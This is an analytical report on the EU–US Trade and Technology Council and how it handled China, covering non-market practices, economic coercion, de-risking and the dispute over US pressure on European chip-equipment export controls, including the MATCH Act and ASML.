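# The EU–US Trade and Technology Council and China: economic security, technology and AI

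## What the Trade and Technology Council was and how China entered its agenda

The EU–US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) was a forum in which American cabinet members and European commissioners tried to coordinate their policies on trade and on technologies such as semiconductors, telecoms networks and artificial intelligence (AI). The two sides launched it in June 2021. Ministers met six times, most recently in April 2024, and ten working groups of officials continued the work between meetings. The ministers published a joint statement after most meetings, and these statements are the main public record of the positions the two sides jointly endorsed.

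China does not appear by name in the first of them, but some passages are hard to read as referring to any other country. The reasons for this lie partly in what each side had concluded about China before 2021 and partly in how the EU makes policy.

### Origin and structure

Phil Hogan, then the EU's trade commissioner, raised the idea of the TTC with the first Trump administration in the summer of 2020 and got little response. The European Commission, the EU's executive, formally proposed it in a policy paper on relations with the United States in December 2020, a month after Joe Biden's election. Institut Montaigne's *Lessons from the TTC for Europe's Foreign Economic Policy* (2025), a French think-tank paper based on interviews with participants, traces the design to the Commission's trade department, which wanted something that would work whoever won the American election. According to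 Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, a German foundation's study, the EU first thought of the TTC as a way to promote trade and improve access to the American market. Relations had been turbulent under Trump, and neither side had the political support to reopen talks on a full free trade agreement. The Biden administration endorsed the idea and helped shape it, and EU and US leaders launched the TTC at their Brussels summit on 15 June 2021.

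The first meeting was nearly postponed. Two weeks beforehand, Australia had cancelled a large order for French submarines in favour of AUKUS, a security pact with the United States and Britain, and France pressed for a delay. The Commission kept the date with the help of a group of central and northern member states.

The same five people chaired all six meetings. Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai led for the United States. Commission Executive Vice-Presidents Margrethe Vestager, responsible for competition and digital policy, and Valdis Dombrovskis, responsible for trade, led for the EU. The meetings produced only five joint statements because each side issued its own account after the fifth meeting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024), a briefing for members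 of Congress.

| Meeting | Date | Place | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29 September 2021 | Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania | Joint statement |
| Second | 16 May 2022 | Paris-Saclay, France | Joint statement |
| Third | 5 December 2022 | College Park, Maryland | Joint statement |
| Fourth | 31 May 2023 | Luleå, Sweden | Joint statement |
| Fifth | 30 January 2024 | Washington, D.C. | Separate readouts |
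| Sixth | 4–5 April 2024 | Leuven, Belgium | Joint statement |

The Pittsburgh statement (U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council, 2021) established the council's ten working groups. Seven of them had tasks related to China. The other three, on climate and clean technology (group 2), data governance and online platforms (group 5), and small firms' access to digital tools (group 9), had little to do with China at the outset.

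- **Technology standards (group 1).** Officials were to share information about technical proposals and defend common interests in international standards bodies, where Chinese companies had become much more active.
- **Secure supply chains (group 3).** The group began with clean energy, pharmaceuticals and critical materials, with a separate track for semiconductors. China was a leading supplier in several of these sectors.
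- **Telecoms security (group 4).** Its remit ran from 5G and undersea cables to data centres, and included finance for secure networks in third countries. Washington had by then spent several years urging Europeans to keep the Chinese manufacturer Huawei out of their networks.
- **Misuse of technology (group 6).** This group dealt with unlawful surveillance, internet shutdowns, foreign disinformation and social scoring.
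- **Export controls (group 7).** Officials were to compare licensing practice and seek "convergent control approaches" for sensitive dual-use technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military uses.
- **Investment screening (group 8).** The two sides were to exchange information on foreign investments that might affect security, including where the money came from.
- **Global trade challenges (group 10).** Its first subject was the practices of "non-market economies".

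The annexes to the Pittsburgh statement come closer to naming China. In the export controls annex, the two sides expressed concern about the "civil-military fusion policies of certain actors". Military-civil fusion is the usual English name for a Chinese policy of moving technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. In the AI annex, they objected that "authoritarian governments are piloting social scoring systems", at a time when nearly all Western discussion of social scoring was about China.

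The seven groups also worked on issues other than China. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave the export controls group its most urgent work, and Institut Montaigne considers the alignment of restrictions on Russia the TTC's most valuable outcome from a European perspective. The groups' subjects also overlapped. In the climate group, the Americans treated steel and aluminium as a problem of Chinese overcapacity, while the Europeans also wanted to discuss decarbonisation.

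### What the TTC could not do

The TTC could not conclude binding agreements. At Pittsburgh the two sides also agreed that their cooperation would not affect either's "regulatory autonomy", so neither had to change its laws. They handled several of the hardest trade disputes in separate talks, including those on steel and aluminium tariffs and on the critical minerals deal that the EU wanted in order to qualify for American electric-vehicle tax credits. Congress had no formal role in approving the TTC's outcomes, which led the Congressional Research Service to ask how durable and enforceable they could be unless Congress wrote them into law.

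A second limit came from inside the EU. Trade policy is an exclusive power of the Union, and the Commission negotiates tariffs for all 27 members, but national security remains the responsibility of each member state. Export controls involve both trade and security. EU law sets a common list of dual-use goods, but national authorities decide which exporters get licences, and governments can add their own controls. Investment screening is similar, in that the Commission can give an opinion on a foreign takeover but the member state concerned makes the decision.

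American officials knew this, and it made them reluctant to engage with the EU when formal consultations on export controls began in 2018, according to an Institut Montaigne report. One description from Brussels of the earlier contacts was "grabbing coffee on the sidelines of a Wassenaar meeting". The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty states that keeps shared lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. To address the problem, the TTC brought member states into its export controls group, the only one of its ten groups with national representatives alongside the Commission. The member states' ambassadors in Brussels had to approve the group's decisions.

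This arrangement worked well enough for sanctions on Russia, and the two sides jointly introduced new items to the Wassenaar list. On China, however, Washington could deal directly with whichever government held the technology. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the main maker of advanced chip-printing machines, and the restrictions on selling such machines to China came from a 2023 understanding between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, not from the TTC. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further and adopted a worldwide export rule for AI chips without first settling it in the TTC, which showed European participants how little the forum bound anyone. The rule put ten EU members in a favoured tier and the rest in a lower one with tighter access.

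### How each side saw China by 2021

The United States had hardened its position on China first. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy of December 2017 classed China with Russia as a "revisionist" power and rejected the assumption that trade and membership of international institutions would turn rivals into trustworthy partners. It also treated economic security as part of national security, which made subsidies, technology transfer and investment matters for security officials as well as trade negotiators. The Biden administration kept most of this assessment when it took office in January 2021, but put far more weight on working with allies. Blinken said that spring that relations with China would be competitive, collaborative or adversarial, depending on the issue.

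The EU had already adopted a similar formula. *EU–China: A Strategic Outlook*, published by the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief in March 2019, described China as simultaneously, depending on the policy area, a partner for cooperation and negotiation, an economic competitor and a "systemic rival" promoting a different model of government. Headlines focused on the rivalry, but in practice the formula also protected the partnership, since it allowed one part of the Commission to investigate Chinese subsidies while another negotiated with Beijing.

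On 30 December 2020, four weeks after proposing the TTC to Washington, the EU concluded an investment agreement in principle with China, even though Biden's incoming national security adviser had publicly asked for early consultations on Chinese economic practices. In March 2021 the EU sanctioned Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang, Beijing responded with sanctions on European parliamentarians and researchers, and in May the European Parliament froze ratification of the agreement. The TTC therefore began while European opinion of China was worsening quickly, but the EU had not given up its three-part description of China. Four years later, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade Relations* (2025) still found that the US and EU shared concerns about Chinese industrial policy, supply chains and coercion but differed on what to do about them.

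The two sides could build on earlier joint statements with Japan about subsidies and forced technology transfer. In December 2017, at a World Trade Organization (WTO) conference in Buenos Aires, the trade ministers of the United States, the EU and Japan began a series of three-way meetings. In their first statement, they criticised government-financed excess capacity, large market-distorting subsidies, state-owned enterprises and forced technology transfer, which means requiring foreign firms to hand over know-how as a condition of doing business. They attributed these practices to "third countries" without naming any. By January 2020 they were proposing that the WTO ban more types of subsidy, such as unlimited state guarantees.

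The Pittsburgh statement's annex on global trade repeats much of this vocabulary. Its list of worrying practices includes forced technology transfer, industrial subsidies and the behaviour of state-owned firms, and adds state-sponsored theft of intellectual property and government targets for market share. The three-way meetings began under Trump, so cooperation on Chinese economic practices and the habit of not naming China predate both the TTC and the Biden administration.

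### Why the texts name no country

Officials call a law or statement "country-agnostic" when it sets general criteria and names no target. The EU strongly prefers such texts, and the first reason is legal. WTO rules generally require a member to treat all other members equally, so a measure built on criteria is easier to defend than one aimed at a single state. For example, EU anti-dumping law used to list non-market economies, including China, whose domestic prices investigators could disregard. In December 2017 the EU replaced the list, for WTO members, with a test for "significant distortions". The test can apply to any country, but the Commission's first country report under it was about China.

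The EU's 27 governments can also agree more easily when none of them has to take a public position on China. In 2021 they included Germany, whose carmakers relied heavily on Chinese buyers, and Lithuania, which left China's forum for central and eastern Europe that May. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), describes the EU's "reluctance to turn the council into an anti-China format" as an obstacle that would have to be removed for the TTC to serve American aims.

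Rules that name no country can also apply to the United States, a further advantage that American officials may have appreciated less. Institut Montaigne calls investment screening "ultimately country-agnostic" and points out that American investors already face more screening procedures in the EU than investors from any other country. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland. One possible response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Tariff and Trade Framework Agreements with Europe* (2026), was the Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law that permits retaliation against economic pressure from any third country. Trump withdrew the threat and the EU did not use the law, but it would not have had that option if the law had applied only to China.

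The convention of not naming China was stricter in the TTC than in transatlantic diplomacy generally. The leaders' statement from the June 2021 summit mentioned China in its foreign policy part but not in the part that set up the TTC, and diplomats had a separate EU–US dialogue on China. Ministers could therefore leave the name out of TTC texts and still discuss China elsewhere. However, this made the texts ambiguous. Each side could accept a phrase such as "non-market practices" while holding its own view of how much China policy it had agreed to, and by the Luleå meeting in 2023 the two sides were arguing over how openly to refer to China.

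### Status since April 2024

Before the Leuven meeting, Blinken had called it the "capstone" of the TTC. With elections coming in both the EU and the US, the ministers left the council's future open and promised to reflect on lessons and possible next steps, Eunews reported. On the usual schedule, another meeting should have followed in late 2024 or early 2025, but none took place.

In March 2025 PISM noted that ending the TTC would require a formal step by one of the parties, and predicted that the new Trump administration would simply stop attending instead. Two months later Institut Montaigne called the TTC "effectively defunct", while noting that nobody had declared its end. Some cooperation continued after the meetings stopped. Technical exchanges on export controls lasted into the first months of the new administration. In Leuven the two sides had also renewed, for three years, their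 early warning system for semiconductor shortages and their exchange of information on semiconductor subsidies, so both formally run until 2027.

The council's status does not appear to have changed in 2026, with no sign of a seventh ministerial meeting, an announced revival or a formal termination. The EU–India Trade and Technology Council, which met in Brussels in July 2026, is a separate body. If anything, the politics have worsened. In *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, Scott (2026) describes the Greenland dispute as a turning point for European officials and calls even promising areas of digital cooperation "currently non-starters".

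The TTC's subjects have moved to other channels. The 2025 EU–US trade framework covers economic security as well as tariffs. In June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for AI and chips, as Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reported. On 30 November 2026 EU trade ministers discussed economic security and relations with the United States, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined them by video link. The meeting summary in the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026) does not mention the TTC.

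## Non-market practices and economic coercion

TTC ministers complained of "non-market policies and practices" and "economic coercion", and readers usually took both complaints to be about China. The two require different evidence and different remedies, although they often appear in the same sentence and can be mistaken for a single complaint.

### What each term means

A non-market practice is a state measure that gives some firms an advantage they would not have in a competitive market. Complaints about these practices concern their effect on competition, whatever the motive. A government that subsidises steel to protect jobs can hurt foreign steelmakers as much as one that does so to drive them out of business.

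The TTC statements give examples of such practices but no legal test. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR)'s *Joint Declaration Against Trade-Related Economic Coercion and Non-Market Policies and Practices* (2023), which the United States and five partners endorsed in June 2023, contains a similar list. Its additions to the Pittsburgh list include excess capacity and government direction of commercial decisions, and its entry on subsidies refers to "pervasive subsidization". Pervasiveness is a matter of degree, and the threshold matters because the United States and the EU were themselves preparing large subsidies for chip factories in 2022.

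A government practises economic coercion when it uses or threatens a trade or investment measure to make another government change a decision. The measure may look ordinary, such as a customs inspection or a food safety ban. Governments rarely admit to coercion, and the six endorsers of the declaration observed that it is "frequently disguised as a legitimate government regulatory or public policy measure". Investigators can establish a subsidy from budgets and company accounts, but to show coercion they have to infer intent from timing, official remarks and the demand being made. An importing country can offset a subsidy with a duty, whereas the response to coercion is to help the target hold out or to threaten retaliation.

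At Luleå, ministers linked non-market practices to economic coercion. In USTR's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), they promised in the same sentence to address non-market practices "designed to reinforce dependencies" and to improve their deterrence of economic coercion. The reasoning is that subsidised producers undercut foreign rivals until they close, leaving importers reliant on one country, whose government can then threaten to withhold supplies.

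Rare earth magnets, which are used in wind turbines and electric cars, show how far such dependence can go. The Paris-Saclay text, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), put China's share at nearly 60% of rare earth mining in 2020 and about 92% of the manufacture of the main type of magnet. But the word "designed" implies a motive, which market share alone cannot prove. The text itself cites another factor, the unwillingness of some countries and companies to pay for clean processing of rare earths. Whatever caused the dependence, Beijing was able to use it in April 2025, when it answered new American tariffs with export licensing for several rare earths and magnets. European manufacturers ran short as well.

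### How the statements named China

For the fifth meeting, which had no joint statement, the entry below relies on the American readout.

| Meeting | China named | Subject | Undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, 2021 | Never | None | Share information on non-market practices; list each side's trade tools |
| Paris-Saclay, 2022 | Three times, all in one annex | Rare earth magnets; Xinjiang | Diversify magnet and solar supply chains |
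| College Park, 2022 | Twice | Medical devices; industrial directives | Build a shared understanding; develop coordinated action on supply chains |
| Luleå, 2023 | Twice | Medical devices; amplification of Russian disinformation | Explore "possible coordinated actions" on devices |
| Washington, 2024 | Never | None | None specific to China |
| Leuven, 2024 | Three times, in two passages | Medical devices; disinformation in the Western Balkans | Monitor the devices sector; help Balkan partners resist disinformation |

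At Pittsburgh, EU officials insisted that the council was not aimed at any single country, while the South China Morning Post's *US, EU meet to forge trade and tech alliance* called China a clear focus of it. China appeared by name in the council's statements from 2022 on, mostly in connection with a specific issue, such as its share of magnet production or its treatment of foreign device makers. One of the three mentions at Paris-Saclay was in a description of an American law against imports from Xinjiang. The broadest criticism came at College Park in December 2022, when ministers referred to "China's economic and industrial directives" in general in USTR's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022). The phrase does not appear in later statements.

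No TTC statement named China in a passage on coercion, but the Luleå statement described the practices in enough detail to nearly identify it. Ministers objected to "opaque regulatory and cybersecurity reviews" and to actions against firms that carry out business checks. In the preceding weeks, Chinese authorities had raided the American due diligence firm Mintz Group and, after a cybersecurity review, barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron.

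American officials shared the Europeans' reticence. When they wrote alone, in the White House's *Readout of U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Fifth Ministerial Meeting* (2024), they did not name China, referring instead to "authoritarian actors" and to dependency on "any one producing country".

### The Luleå draft

TTC statements were not binding, but the Commission still sought the member states' approval before agreeing to one. In November 2022, about two weeks before the College Park meeting, it sent them the draft text in the Council of the European Union's *(Draft) EU-US Joint Statement of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2022). On 4 April 2023, it announced its plan to negotiate a statement for the Luleå meeting. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2023), dated 17 May, put that draft on the agenda of the national ambassadors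 in Brussels.

On 26 May, four days before the meeting opened, the 27 EU governments were still divided over the language on coercion and over whether to use China as an example, according to Agence Europe's *EU and Washington try to find right language on China’s uncompetitive practices*. One draft criticised Beijing's "anticompetitive and harmful non-market policies and practices", according to Bermingham's South China Morning Post article *US and EU officials developing guidelines for AI and other new tech*. France and Italy may have objected to references to China as a non-market economy, according to a second-hand summary of Bloomberg's reporting in News Sniffer's *EU to break ranks with US on Russia and China trade*.

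The ambassadors approved a milder version on 30 May. Agence Europe's *EU27 get agreement on softening language on China in joint statement* gives the most precise account of the change. The draft had expressed concern about the effect of non-market policies on the world's supply of semiconductors, "in particular by China". At the request of several member states, the Commission persuaded Washington to delete those four words. On medical devices, the ministers said in the final text that they had "exchanged views and information" about practices in China and were exploring a coordinated response.

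Journalists read the final text in opposite ways. Bermingham stressed that the Europeans had watered it down, and BNN Bloomberg (2023) noted that it largely avoided mentioning Beijing. Reuters' correspondent Blenkinsop led with the two sides' pledge to "join forces to counter China's non-market economic practices and disinformation". Both readings are defensible, depending on which earlier text is used for comparison. The final text was softer than the draft. Compared with the College Park statement, it was firmer on medical devices, where the two sides had so far only begun to exchange information, and weaker on Chinese industrial policy as a whole.

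The deletion of the phrase is good evidence that several governments did not want to name China in the sentence on chips, but not that they disagreed with Washington about Chinese chip policy, since all 27 approved a sentence expressing the same concern. Counting mentions of China does not help much, because a draft that Reuters saw in mid-May also had only two, according to a report carried by Lincoln Daily News, the same number as the final text. Negotiators may have added references after mid-May and then cut them, or the two mentions in the draft may not have been the two that survived. The published reports do not show whether either happened, or who first wrote the disputed passages.

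### Medical devices and legacy chips

The EU and the US chose medical devices as a shared priority at Paris-Saclay. Critics accused China of closing its market to foreign manufacturers and discriminating against them in public tenders, Blenkinsop reported. Two years later at Leuven, ministers said in USTR's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) that they had raised their concerns with other countries and "conveyed these concerns directly to China", and they promised to keep monitoring the sector. The statement no longer mentioned the coordinated actions they had been exploring at Luleå.

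The EU then acted alone, though the TTC may have helped officials build the case. Within three weeks of the Leuven meeting, the Commission opened an investigation under its International Procurement Instrument, a law it can use when another country shuts European firms out of public contracts. In June 2025 it barred Chinese companies from most EU public tenders for medical devices worth more than €5 million. China imposed similar limits on European firms a few weeks later. By September 2025 Washington had opened its own national security investigation into medical device imports from all countries, including EU members.

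The two sides handled legacy chips in a similar way. Cars, factory equipment and household appliances use huge numbers of these semiconductors, which are made with older production methods. Officials feared that subsidised Chinese factories would flood the market and force competitors to close. At Luleå the two sides agreed to exchange market intelligence and "explore cooperative measures". In January 2024 they held a round table with chip companies in Washington, and the United States began surveying how its industries used such chips. At Leuven they committed to consult each other on planned actions and said they "may develop joint or cooperative measures".

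On Chinese semiconductors, the TTC produced shared information and some joint diplomacy, but the EU and the United States each made their own decisions about penalties. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would double its tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50%, and that December it opened an investigation into Chinese legacy chips under American trade law. A year later, the Trump administration found that China's practices justified action, but set the additional tariff at zero until June 2027.

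A dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of legacy chips based in the Netherlands, complicates the theory that ministers set out at Luleå. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took powers over the company's management, citing concerns about how its owner was running it. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and European carmakers warned of stoppages. Blocking exports in response to a government's decision looks much like coercion. But Europe was vulnerable largely because Nexperia packaged most of its chips in China, a common commercial arrangement that can be explained without any non-market practice.

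### Testing the definition of coercion

European officials cite Lithuania more often than any other case of economic coercion by China. In November 2021 Lithuania allowed Taiwan to open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese", although most countries insist on "Taipei". China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, downgraded diplomatic relations. Lithuanian exporters then found they could no longer clear goods through Chinese customs, and the Commission reported pressure on companies elsewhere in the EU to remove Lithuanian components from products bound for China. By the Commission's figures, Lithuania's exports to China fell by about 80% in the first ten months of 2022 from a year earlier.

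China denied ordering a boycott and gave sanitary reasons for the few bans it announced openly. The EU complained to the WTO in January 2022, suspended the case two years later and then let it lapse, so no panel ruled on it. A ruling might not have settled whether China had used coercion, because WTO law deals with discrimination and import restrictions and does not make political pressure an offence. Blenkinsop mentioned Lithuania when he explained the coercion pledge at Luleå, but the ministers did not mention it in any of their joint statements.

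The six-country declaration came nine days after the Luleå meeting. Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed it, so the only G7 countries missing were the three EU members, France, Germany and Italy. The EU's absence does not prove that it rejected the idea, since it had joined a G7 leaders' statement on economic security, including coercion, three weeks earlier. The declaration broadly exempts trade remedies, "national security measures and sanctions" and other public policy measures, provided that governments adopt them openly and in good faith, but it sets up no body to judge good faith. The exemption allowed Washington to endorse the declaration without accepting Beijing's view that US restrictions on chip sales to China were coercive.

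The EU wrote its own definition of economic coercion into the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. The instrument applies when a non-EU country uses or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the Union or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The Commission has about four months to examine a case. The member states then decide by qualified majority whether coercion exists, normally within eight to ten weeks, so no single government can block the finding. If talks fail, the EU can retaliate with tariffs, limits on services and investment, or exclusion from public contracts. The Commission must also consider whether the other country is acting on a "legitimate concern that is internationally recognised", which is a narrower justification than the declaration's reference to national security.

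At Luleå the two sides had welcomed progress on this law, presumably with China in mind. In January 2026 President Trump's threats over Greenland made it relevant to the United States. He threatened eight countries, six of them EU members, with tariffs of 10% from February and 25% from June until there was a deal for the United States to buy the island, a self-governing part of Denmark. It is hard to think of a clearer fit with the law's definition, since he threatened a trade measure, made a specific demand and sought to change a sovereign decision. Trump argued that the United States needed Greenland for its security, but that is not grounds under any international rule for demanding an ally's territory.

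EU governments disagreed about using the law against an ally. French President Emmanuel Macron called for the EU to activate it, other governments preferred to negotiate first, and Trump dropped the tariff threat within days. Because the procedure can take six months, the law was unlikely to produce countermeasures before the first tariffs were due. Its supporters can reply that the possibility of retaliation may have influenced Washington, but the episode was too short, and had too many other causes, to show this.

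The burden of proof also complicates the EU's dealings with China. In May 2026 five capitals asked for a more aggressive trade policy, including a "resilience tool". Verdes's *Ahead of a policy debate on China at European Commission, five capitals* describes a tool that would let the EU impose extra duties or quotas once the concentration of its supply of a product passed a set threshold. On that description, dependence itself would be the trigger, and officials would not have to prove an unfair subsidy or a coercive motive. The Star's *Major EU countries push for tougher China policy ahead of Brussels debate* (2026) reported that Germany had not yet taken a position and that its economy minister was about to visit Beijing with companies that had invested heavily in China. Officials in Brussels hoped that the effect on industry of a new surge in Chinese exports, which some call "China Shock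 2.0", would move Berlin towards a tougher line.

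## De-risking and trusted technology

The "resilience tool" that five governments requested in May 2026 is part of a policy that Europeans call de-risking, which means reducing selected dependencies and technology transfers while keeping most trade. Decoupling means broadly separating two economies, or their technology sectors. The two policies differ in extent, so a government that applies de-risking to enough products will end up close to decoupling. In April 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, enough to stop much of the trade. The United States and China cut their tariffs about a month later, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that neither side wanted to decouple.

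### One word for two policies

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, popularised the term "de-risking" in a Brussels speech on 30 March 2023. She called decoupling from China "neither viable – nor in Europe's interest" and proposed to de-risk instead. Much of her argument concerned European imports from China, such as rare earths, though she also suggested new checks on European investment in sensitive technologies abroad. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, adopted the term in a speech in Washington on 27 April. The G7 leaders used it in their Hiroshima communiqué on 20 May, adding that they did not seek to thwart China's economic progress.

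Sullivan was describing an existing policy with a different emphasis. In September 2022 he had said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The following month the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American de-risking was mostly about what China could obtain from the United States and its allies, while European de-risking was mostly about what China could withhold from Europe. The American approach requires far more cooperation from allies. A European carmaker can look for magnets outside China without consulting the US government, but American controls on chipmaking equipment depend on Dutch and Japanese companies following similar rules.

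Europe has done less de-risking than its leaders' speeches suggest. In May 2025, Institut Montaigne found that European dependence on China was still deepening, partly because the green transition increased demand for Chinese components. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) sees a "major hawkish turn" since then, which he attributes to China's overcapacity and dominance of supply chains. He still considers European policy "fundamentally defensive".

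### The argument for common export controls

Washington argues that Europe should match US controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. It contends that these goods strengthen China's armed forces and its AI, and that the controls fail if allied suppliers do not adopt them too. Members of Congress set out much of this reasoning in the opening section of the MATCH Act, a bill they introduced in April 2026. Its revised text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), describes AI and similar applications as "transforming military affairs and the balance of power".

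In Europe the argument mostly concerns ASML, whose machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Its most advanced models use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and no other company makes EUV machines. Older models use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength and prints coarser patterns. The best of these, known as immersion machines, use a film of water to sharpen the image. Chipmakers can produce fairly advanced chips with immersion machines by exposing the same layer several times, though this costs more.

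European governments largely accept the military part of the case. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. When it announced controls on immersion machines in March 2023, it gave security reasons without naming China or the company. AI is more contentious. According to Reiners, European governments have no interest in undermining China's AI sector, and the EU benefits when Chinese developers compete with the closed models of American labs.

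American policy has been inconsistent on this point. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 model to approved Chinese customers. Selling China finished chips makes it awkward to tell the Dutch that Chinese AI is too dangerous for them to supply older chip-printing machines. However, many supporters of the MATCH Act also opposed the chip sales, so the inconsistency is largely between Congress and the White House.

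The EU and the United States agreed in principle at Pittsburgh in 2021 that a multilateral approach to export controls is the most effective. After the January 2023 understanding with the United States and Japan, the Dutch government required ASML to obtain a licence to export its newer immersion machines, starting that September. But American rules remained broader. They restrict almost any equipment or technical help for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, whereas the Dutch government controls particular machines and decides on licences case by case.

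FDD Action calls this difference the "allied gap" in *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026). In its *STATEMENT* on the bill, the Vandenberg Coalition complains that Dutch and Japanese companies have no "matching restrictions". Their governments do have rules, but these are narrower.

On 30 November 2026 Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, defended the EU's export controls as effective and insisted that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026). This does not quite answer the American complaint, because the bill's supporters object mainly to sales and repairs that Dutch law allows. Šefčovič may be right that there is no leakage in the usual sense of goods reaching buyers whom the law forbids.

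Their best evidence dates from August 2023, when Huawei released a phone containing a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it almost certainly used immersion machines it had bought legally.

The two sides also disagree about how long controls would work even if every ally adopted them. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Chairman Brian Mast predicts that China will be unable to make its own chips for years without foreign tools. ASML argues that a cut-off would speed up the development of Chinese tools, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese digest of press reports. ASML's forecast suits its commercial interests, but both predictions may be right, since controls could slow Chinese chipmakers this decade and create a strong competitor to ASML in the next.

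The Dutch government assesses export risks independently of ASML and Washington. Institut Montaigne found that it had invested in its own intelligence on who uses exported technology, and that its assessments were sometimes more accurate than American ones. This strengthened its position in talks with Washington.

### The MATCH Act

A European government could accept that export controls fail when other countries don't match them, and still want to negotiate the common rules. The United States has tried before to force a European government to match its controls. In October 2023 it applied its own licensing rules to some sales of two older models of ASML's immersion lithography machines, because they contained American parts, but it exempted exports from countries that had their own controls on the machines. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both models in September 2024.

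The bill would turn this approach into a general procedure. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the House on 2 April 2026. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, is among the sponsors of S. 4281, the Senate version. The original text named five Chinese companies and gave allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The House committee took up a longer version on 22 April and advanced the bill the same day. Its main terms are:

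- American agencies would list "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools that China and other "countries of concern" cannot produce in quantity at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Immersion machines would be on the list from the start.
- Allies that make such tools would have 240 days, with one possible extension of 60, to adopt controls with the same practical effect. They would have to refuse most exports of the listed equipment to China and require licences for servicing, which includes repairs, software updates and training.
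- If an ally did not comply, the US Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to its companies. Any American content above zero per cent could bring a machine under American law.
- The department could lift those controls once the ally had adopted its own, and would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules.
- Existing factories in China that foreign companies own and operate would be exempt from the countrywide controls. The law would expire after five years.

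The bill names China, unlike EU laws of this kind. Its sponsors also have a commercial aim, a "level global playing field", because American toolmakers lose Chinese orders that Dutch and Japanese rivals can still fill.

Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by early December 2026. Supporters had been trying since July to add it and two other China-related export control measures to the annual defence bill, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the act too broad and thought it might slip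 to 2027. The final deadline for allies is also uncertain, because some December reports still gave it as 150 days.

The Dutch government calls the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, summarized Politico's reporting in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) and reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at the trade ministers' meeting on 30 November. Germany also has an industrial stake, since two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. After the meeting, Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing".

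This is close to what the two sides agreed at Pittsburgh, where they recognised the importance of consulting each other before introducing controls outside the multilateral regimes. But they added "where appropriate and feasible", so Europeans cannot accuse Washington of breaking a firm promise. The bill requires talks with allies but fixes the result in advance. Its defenders can reply that American officials have been negotiating over ASML for years, and that Chinese factories still run the machines they bought during that time.

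China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites JPMorgan's estimate of a 10% cut in forecast revenue for 2028. If China's share of sales would otherwise have held steady, that estimate implies that ASML would keep or replace about half of its Chinese business.

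Reiners also warns that Beijing might punish the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with Washington. He expects the White House to have some discretion over enforcement, which would help ASML for now but leave it exposed to a more hawkish president.

### What the TTC did about controls and chip shortages

Participants told Institut Montaigne that the TTC had brought an unprecedented level of cooperation on export controls. Officials exchanged information on licensing, began discussing enforcement and took first steps towards aligning their rules. They also jointly secured additions to the Wassenaar list, including one on military uses of marine toxins, which had little to do with the dispute over ASML.

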